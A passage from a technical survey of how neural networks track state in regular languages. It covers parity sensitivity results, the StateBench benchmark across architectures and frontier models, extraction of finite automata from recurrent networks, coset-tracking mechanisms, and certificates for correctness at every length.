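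This magnification is fragile. In Chiang and Cholak's network for parity, the last normalisation receives $(s, -s, 0, \ldots, 0)$, where $|s|$ is about 0.0000015 for strings of length 1,000. If the vector has ten entries, normalisation turns the first entry into 2.24 or −2.24, depending on the sign of $s$. But if a slight change in one bias adds 0.001 to the third entry, normalisation magnifies that error instead, and the first entry becomes about −0.33 for both odd and even strings.

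To show that the problem is general, Hahn and Rofin measured how much a transformer's output changes when its parameters $\theta$ move by a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $T_\theta(x)$ is the output for the string $x$, with 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. If the vectors have length $d > 12L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, then

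$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} L_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $\mathrm{as}_n$ is the average sensitivity and the last term is tiny for wide networks. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. However small the change in the weights, it ruins the answers on sufficiently long strings. For majority and for the first symbol, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ tends to 0, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

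Training can still succeed at moderate lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on one length at a time, from 4 to 30, and kept only the runs that converged. In 39 successful runs on parity with 25-symbol inputs, the sharpness $L_{\rho,n}$ jumped as the loss fell to zero, as expected if the solution lies in a steep and narrow part of the loss landscape.

When transformers were trained on part of the table of a random function of ten bits, they filled in the rest with a function that was less sensitive than the original and required less sharpness to fit.

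The theorem concerns only very long strings and transformers without causal masking, and it describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it.

Theorems about long inputs can mislead when applied to short strings. Kövér and colleagues proved that the weights that compute parity on long inputs occupy zero volume. Their theorem also applies to checking the first symbol, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. At these lengths, average sensitivity seems to be a better guide to which languages are hard for transformers to learn.

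### Supervising the intermediate states

One objection is that parity is hard only because networks are usually trained with a single label for a long computation. Several results support this. If the network writes the running parity after each symbol, each new value depends only on the previous value and one input symbol, so the sensitivity of each step stays bounded. Hahn and Rofin found little sharpness in this setting, even for inputs of about 300 symbols.

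Kim and Suzuki proved a similar contrast for $k$-parity, the parity of $k$ unknown positions in a longer string. A one-layer transformer can learn the task in one gradient update if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the correct earlier values are supplied during training. Without intermediate supervision, finite-precision gradient methods need many steps. Part of the difficulty in $k$-parity is finding the relevant positions, which ordinary parity does not require.

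So training method explains some failures, especially at the lengths used in training, but not why Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers needed more data as the maximum length grew, even with a chain. In principle, a chain uses the same rule at every step, so longer strings should help training by giving more examples of that rule, as they did for the recurrent networks with totals beside each symbol.

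### StateBench

The experiments so far use different tasks for different classes of language, so a difference in scores could come from the wording or the number of symbols. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which derives four versions of each problem from a single list of variable assignments. The versions match the R-trivial, aperiodic, soluble and general classes.

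Each original list mixes two kinds of assignment. Some give a variable a new constant, and others swap two variables through a temporary one. Suppose that $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and the temporary variable $t = 9$, with arithmetic modulo 100. A swap of $a$ and $b$ becomes:

| Level | Assignments | Final $a$, $b$, $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| General | $t = a$, then $a = b$, then $b = t$ | 5, 3, 3 |
| Soluble | $t = t + 94$, then $a = a + 2$, then $b = b + 98$ | 5, 3, 3 |
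| Aperiodic | $t = 3$, then $a = 5$, then $b = 3$ | 5, 3, 3 |
| R-trivial | $t = 9$, then $a = 3$, then $b = 5$ | 3, 5, 9 |

The four versions have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same positions. At the R-trivial level, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so a network can answer correctly from any mention of the variable.

Some problems at the general level are soluble. StateBench uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables besides the temporary one. With 2 or 4, the swaps can rearrange at most four values, and the rearrangements of four objects form a soluble group. Only problems with 8 or 16 variables go beyond the soluble class. Separate scores for each number of variables would show how much of the difficulty comes from these larger problems.

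### Training on 256 updates and testing on 64,000

The first experiment trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 updates, and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. It compared transformers, Gated DeltaNet, and hybrids that combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention. The recurrent models came in two versions, one with eigenvalues from 0 to 1 and one with eigenvalues from −1 to 1.

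| Model | R-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | declines just beyond 256 | fails on longer inputs | not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | declines after about 2,500 | fails on longer inputs | not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect up to 256, then declines |
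| Gated DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | holds up to about 2,500 |
| Hybrids | nearly perfect to 64,000 | nearly perfect to 64,000 | longer range with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 |

The results broadly follow the order the theory predicts, but differ in some details. Even fixed-precision soft attention can recognise R-trivial languages at every length, yet the trained transformers failed on long R-trivial problems. These problems hardly require state tracking, since the answer appears many times in the text, so the failure more likely comes from attention itself, perhaps because its weight is spread too thinly over long inputs.

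Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 can solve every finite word problem with suitable weights, but training found a solution that worked only up to about ten times the training length. This failure of length generalisation does not contradict the theorem that suitable weights exist.

The success of models with the narrower eigenvalue range on soluble problems is more surprising, because a Gated DeltaNet of this kind cannot compute parity in exact arithmetic. Rounding makes some cyclic counting possible, but nobody has shown that the trained models rely on it. The problems may also contain a shortcut. StateBench chooses each increment to produce the same value that a copy would have given, so the correct value is always one the text has already assigned to some variable. A model could use this to narrow down the possible answers without adding up every increment.

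### The role of position encodings

A poor position encoding could also make a transformer fail on long inputs. On StateBench's two easiest levels, rotary encodings extended the range of accurate answers about tenfold. Even with these encodings, the transformers did not stay accurate up to 64,000 updates or fully learn the general level at the training lengths.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a better encoding would be enough for parity. Hahn and Rofin's theorem holds for any position encoding and concerns changes only to the other parameters, so a transformer that computes parity in one pass remains fragile on long strings.

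### How much sensitivity explains

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final answer. The medians were:

| Level | Median share of sensitive steps |
|---|---|
| R-trivial | 0.08 |
| Aperiodic | 0.08 |
| Soluble | 0.76 |
| General | 0.75 |

This only partly supports Hahn and Rofin's explanation. Sensitivity separates the two easier levels from the two harder ones, and within the general level the trained models did worse on more sensitive problems. But the soluble and general levels are about equally sensitive, and the paper reports that the general level was the only one transformers failed to learn at the training lengths. So the way the updates combine must also matter. Sensitivity also does not explain the failures on long R-trivial problems, where sensitivity is very low.

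The link within the general level may have another cause. Assigning a variable a new constant erases its history, so a problem with few such assignments has both many sensitive steps and long chains of updates that depend on each other. A model that occasionally makes mistakes when composing updates would do badly on these problems even if sensitivity itself caused no difficulty.

Presenting the training problems in order of increasing sensitivity made almost no difference to Gated DeltaNet, the hybrids, or the transformers without position encodings. It slightly helped the transformers with rotary encodings at the training lengths.

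### Pretrained models and the wording of the problem

Pretrained models have to solve StateBench without special training, so the wording of a problem could matter as much as its algebra. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* therefore puts each problem into six formats, including computer code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, descriptions of people moving between rooms, and an essay with "magic numbers" hidden in it. The open models chose among five possible final states, and the main results give each model's score in its best format.

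The largest open models were two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a transformer and a hybrid with eigenvalues from −1 to 1. Both did well on R-trivial problems, but reached only about 90% accuracy on aperiodic ones and became less accurate as the inputs grew longer. On general problems, every open model performed at chance at every input length.

The format had a large effect on the easier problems. Small models were almost perfect on R-trivial problems in the magic-number format and near chance on the same problems in the spreadsheet format. Using only one format in a benchmark could therefore make difficulty with the wording look like an inability to track state. At the general level, by contrast, the models failed in all six formats.

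That failure is little evidence about whether the hybrid architecture can do the task. Gated DeltaNet models with 275 million parameters and the same eigenvalue range learned the general level perfectly at the training lengths when trained on it directly. The larger hybrid apparently did not learn it from ordinary pretraining.

### Frontier models

The benchmark also tested four closed models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final values themselves. All four did well on R-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general problems, their accuracy fell as the inputs grew and dropped to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The longest prompts use about 15 tokens per update, so that range is very roughly 700 to 4,000 updates.

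The paper calls these reasoning models but does not state how much they could write before answering or whether they could use tools, both of which affect what the result means. The limit on fixed-depth transformers applies to answers given after a single pass, while a chain of reasoning with one step per update is enough for any regular language. If the models had little room to reason, their failure is close to what the theory predicts for transformers. If they had plenty of room, the more likely cause is rare mistakes that add up over a long chain.

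A model with a code interpreter could avoid the problem by running the assignments as a program. All three companies have released newer models, so these scores also don't measure the best systems available in December 2026.

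## Automata found inside trained networks

A test score does not show how a network reaches its answers. Every recurrent network with a fixed number of bits per value is a finite automaton, but it may have $2^{1600}$ states. Researchers have therefore looked for much smaller automata that describe what a trained network does, including on untested strings.

### Dividing the state space into regions

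The oldest approach treats nearby state vectors as one state. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They cut that range into $q$ equal parts, which divides the state space of $N$ units into $q^N$ regions. They started in the region that contains $h_0$, fed in each symbol, recorded the region the network moved to, and did the same from every new region. The regions reached became the states of a DFA, and a standard algorithm merged equivalent states.

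In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the same group generated a random 10-state automaton without looking at it and trained networks on 1,000 strings that the automaton had labelled. The networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%. The researchers then extracted automata with several values of $q$ and chose the small one that appeared most often. It matched the original automaton exactly, so it made no errors on strings of any length. Extraction can improve on the network because it discards the small deviations that build up in the state vector over a long string.

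The number of regions grows too fast for larger networks. With only two parts per unit, 50 units give $2^{50}$ regions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tried the method on networks of that size and above. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. Clustering algorithms such as k-means avoid this problem by grouping only the vectors a network visits, but the user has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

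### Merging states, step by step

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with too many states and merge them. A tanh network with two units is enough to show how this works. It recognises $(ab)^*$ with the update $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + u_{x_t})$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&2\\2&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u_a = \begin{pmatrix} -4\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\-4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad h_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

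The network accepts if the first entry of its state is positive.

1. Run the network on a few strings, here $abab$ and $aab$, and record its state and its answer after every prefix.
2. Build a tree with one state per prefix. This automaton has only memorised the sample and accepts nothing longer.
3. Merge two states if the network gave the same answer at both and the cosine similarity of their vectors is above $1 - \kappa$. Merrill and Tsilivis normally use $\kappa = 0.01$.

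| Prefix | State vector | Accepts? | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (1.00, −1.00) | yes | $p$ |
| $a$ | (−1.00, 0.96) | no | $q$ |
| $ab$ | (0.96, −1.00) | yes | $p$ |
| $aba$ | (−1.00, 0.96) | no | $q$ |
| $abab$ | (0.96, −1.00) | yes | $p$ |
| $aa$ | (−0.97, −0.96) | no | dead |
| $aab$ | (−0.96, −1.00) | no | dead |

Merging turns the path from $p$ to $q$ to the next $p$ into a loop, so the automaton now accepts $ab$ repeated any number of times. It rejects a string when it has no transition for a symbol, such as an initial $b$. The network's answers alone would not have been enough to guide the merging, because the network rejects both $a$ and $aa$, but adding $b$ produces an accepted string only from $a$.

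On a trained network for this language, a threshold of $\kappa = 0.5$ merged so many states that the resulting automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold left many redundant states, which minimisation then removed.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained Elman networks with 100 units on the seven Tomita languages and extracted automata from 300 short strings each. For the first six languages, they recovered the correct DFA every time. For the seventh, $b^*a^*b^*a^*$, they recovered it in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means clustering also succeeded on the first six but reached only 57% on the seventh.

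### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues use the network as a teacher for L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns a DFA from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string is in the language, and running the network gives the answer. The second is whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it is not, the teacher must supply a string that the DFA misclassifies.

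Nobody can check a DFA against a network on every string, so Weiss and colleagues compare it with a rough division of the network's state space, starting with a single region. They explore the DFA and the regions together. Suppose two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different states of the DFA. L* produces only minimal DFAs, so there is some ending $s$ for which the DFA accepts one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and rejects the other. They run the network on both. If its answer differs from the DFA's on either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises the DFA. If the answers match on both, the region was too coarse, and they split it.

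This method recovered the correct DFA from GRUs trained on each Tomita language in under two seconds. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, it recovered the exact target from 36 of 54 networks trained on random regular languages. Agreement between the DFA and the regions doesn't prove that the DFA matches the network, since the DFA and the regions can both miss the same behaviour.

Extraction was informative even when it failed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The search soon turned up *25.net*, which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign. After almost three minutes L* produced a DFA with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training set, and the extraction then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network. They found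 similarly simple errors in many networks with perfect test scores.

Even where extraction works, the network may not separate states as the minimal DFA does. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) examined recurrent networks trained on about 500 regular languages and found that their hidden states often matched a coarser automaton, in which several states of the minimal DFA were merged. For any two states of a minimal DFA, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so these networks either misclassify some strings or distinguish the merged states in a way the decoder missed.

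### Two mechanisms in transformers

A transformer has no single state vector to cluster, so researchers look for traces of particular algorithms in its layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects to predict the arrangement after each permutation. It used two main tests. In probing, a simple classifier is trained to predict the arrangement, or part of it, from the vectors in one layer. In patching, the researchers take two sequences that differ only in their first permutation. While the model processes one, they replace its vectors at the first $t$ positions of a layer with those from the other and check whether the final answer changes.

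Some models behaved as if they used the scan that combines neighbouring effects in pairs. In deeper layers, information about the first permutation had already spread to later positions, so the prefix that researchers had to overwrite to change the answer grew exponentially with depth.

Other models first computed the parity of the arrangement, which is whether reaching it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Heads in their early layers attended to the odd permutations, and counting these gives the parity. This halves the number of possible answers, but the models still needed a scan to determine the arrangement. For three objects, their final vectors formed a triangular prism, with the three even arrangements on one triangular face and the three odd ones on the other. On longer sequences, these models still got the parity right after they had started getting the arrangement wrong, whereas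 the pure scan models began to fail on both at the same length and usually generalised to longer sequences than the parity models did.

Architecture and initial weights had the largest influence on which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the pure scan and the parity version, while Pythia models tended to learn the pure scan if pretrained and the parity version if trained from scratch. The order of the training data alone could also decide the mechanism. Training on parity first pushed models towards the parity version.

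The study found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of the constant-depth solution that exists for three objects. Its tests can rule out an algorithm but cannot prove that a model uses it.

### Cosets

Parity is one example of a partial description of the state. The table lists the six arrangements of three balls, giving the new positions of the balls that start in positions 1, 2 and 3:

| | Ball 3 in position 1 | Ball 3 in position 2 | Ball 3 in position 3 |
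|---|---|---|---|
| **Even** | 231 | 312 | 123 |
| **Odd** | 321 | 132 | 213 |

A subgroup $H$ is a part of a group that is itself a group. The right coset $Hq$ contains every result of applying an element of $H$ and then $q$. If $H$ consists of "do nothing" and "swap positions 1 and 2", its right cosets are the three columns, because neither element moves ball 3. If $H$ consists of the even arrangements, its cosets are the two rows.

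A network that reads one symbol at a time can track either the row (parity) or the column (the position of ball 3), since the next permutation determines the new position of ball 3 from its old one. A network that combines two blocks of symbols can track only the row. The parities of the two blocks give the parity of the whole. But if the first block leaves ball 3 in position 1, its final position depends on where the second block sends a ball from position 1, and the second block's column gives only where it sends a ball from position 3. The cosets of a subgroup $H$ can be combined exactly when $H$ is normal, meaning that $Hq = qH$ for every $q$.

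Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that trained networks often learn the coset before the exact state, or instead of it. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 group elements. On the 12 even arrangements of four objects, one transformer identified the correct coset of four arrangements 99.96% of the time from position 17 onwards, but the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time, about what random guessing among the four would give. On all 120 arrangements of five objects, the transformers learned parity but identified the exact arrangement only about one time in 60.

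In these experiments, shuffling the earlier symbols hardly changed the transformers' predictions, except near the start of a sequence, where the transformers tracked the exact state. Zhang and Li proved that if a model ignores symbol order, its best possible accuracy on long random sequences approaches one divided by the size of the coset that the symbol counts determine.

These results look worse than those of the fine-tuned language models, and depth may be part of the reason, since four rounds of pairing cover only 16 symbols. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because the group of permutations of four objects is solvable, so some fixed depth is enough for every length. Yet after five million training updates, a transformer tracked this group exactly for only nine symbols. Zhang and Li observed that the training signals for distinguishing members of a coset largely cancel when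 averaged over examples. Their attempts to correct this did not extend the length that the transformer could track exactly, so they leave the cause open.

### Coset stages in LSTMs and GRUs

Two-layer LSTMs and GRUs went further than the five transformers in the comparison, which had about as many parameters and all stopped at parity. On five objects, one LSTM first tracked cosets of a subgroup with 24 elements, which amounts to knowing where one object is. It then tracked cosets of subgroups with 6 and 2 elements, and finally the exact arrangement. None of these three subgroups is normal.

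The contrast is sharpest on $A_5$, the group of 60 even arrangements of five balls, whose only normal subgroups are itself and the identity. All six recurrent networks that Zhang and Li studied on this group went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of only two balls. Three even arrangements are consistent with those positions, and accuracy stayed near one third during this stage. All six networks later tracked all five balls almost exactly, although one LSTM then stopped doing so.

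To test whether the networks use this partial state, Zhang and Li copied a few components of the state vector from one sequence into another and let the network continue. Over the next 50 symbols, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the coset of the sequence that supplied the components. In four of the six networks, three directions in the state space were enough. The average vectors for the 20 cosets lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each input symbol approximately rotated these averages.

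Zhang and Li treat the difference between architectures as an observation about training, not a limit on transformers. One transformer with added feedback from earlier positions did go through a stage with a non-normal subgroup.

### Stability over long inputs

In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) argued that trained networks perform worse on long strings because their representations of the automaton's states are unstable. Omlin and Giles's hand-built weights avoid this instability.

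Training a network beyond perfect accuracy can make its automaton easier to extract. Merrill and Tsilivis's networks reached perfect accuracy within two epochs (passes through the training data), but after about 20 epochs their extraction method needed fewer strings and usually found fewer redundant states. This is probably because the weights keep growing, which brings the networks closer to saturation and makes vectors for the same state nearly identical. Stability then becomes more plausible, but it is not guaranteed for strings of every length.

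### Certificates for every length

A certificate is a property of the weights that guarantees correct answers on strings of any length. Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* (2026), studies one for Elman networks. It requires a set of state vectors that is forward-invariant, meaning that no symbol can take the network out of it. The output must also have a positive margin on this set, meaning that the network accepts every vector in it by at least some fixed amount.

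Once a string brings the network into this set, the network accepts that string and all its continuations. If the network is correct, all those continuations belong to the language. States of a minimal DFA that accept the same continuations are identical, so the DFA must be in an absorbing accepting state, meaning an accepting state $q_a$ with $\delta(q_a, \sigma) = q_a$ for every symbol $\sigma$. The minimal DFA for "contains a 1" has such a state, but the minimal DFAs for $(ab)^*$ and parity do not. In parity, another 1 always changes the answer.

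Bugaud proved that an absorbing accepting state is necessary, but has only experimental evidence that it is sufficient. The condition also does not match the algebraic classes. For example, the language of strings that contain a # and have an even number of 1s before the first # has an absorbing accepting state, but a network must compute parity to reach it. An invariant set for that state cannot show that the network counts correctly before the first #.

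None of this contradicts the constructions that recognise every regular language, such as the one in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*. They keep the automaton's states in separate regions, and let symbols move the network between regions. The two-unit network for $(ab)^*$ has such a certificate:

| Region | First entry | Second entry | After $a$ | After $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (accept) | at least 0.9 | at most −0.9 | $q$ | dead |
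| $q$ (reject) | at most −0.9 | at least 0.9 | dead | $p$ |
| dead (reject) | at most −0.9 | at most −0.9 | dead | dead |

In the first row, the network starts from any vector in $p$ and reads $a$. The new first entry is at most $\tanh(-5.8)$, which is almost −1, and the new second entry is at least $\tanh(1.8) \approx 0.95$, so the network is in $q$. The other cases are similar, so the network is correct on strings of every length, although no single accepting region is forward-invariant.

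In Bugaud's experiments, a training procedure designed around the certificate succeeded in all 350 cases on 42 languages with an absorbing accepting state. On 12 languages without one, it succeeded at most 7% of the time, while ordinary training succeeded 63% to 100% of the time. Those languages are therefore learnable, but the special procedure makes them harder to learn. A related study, *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* (2026), tested ten certified networks on strings of a million symbols, about 67,000 times the training length, and none made an error. But its method certified only one of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs, and it wrongly certified some networks that had too few units for their task.
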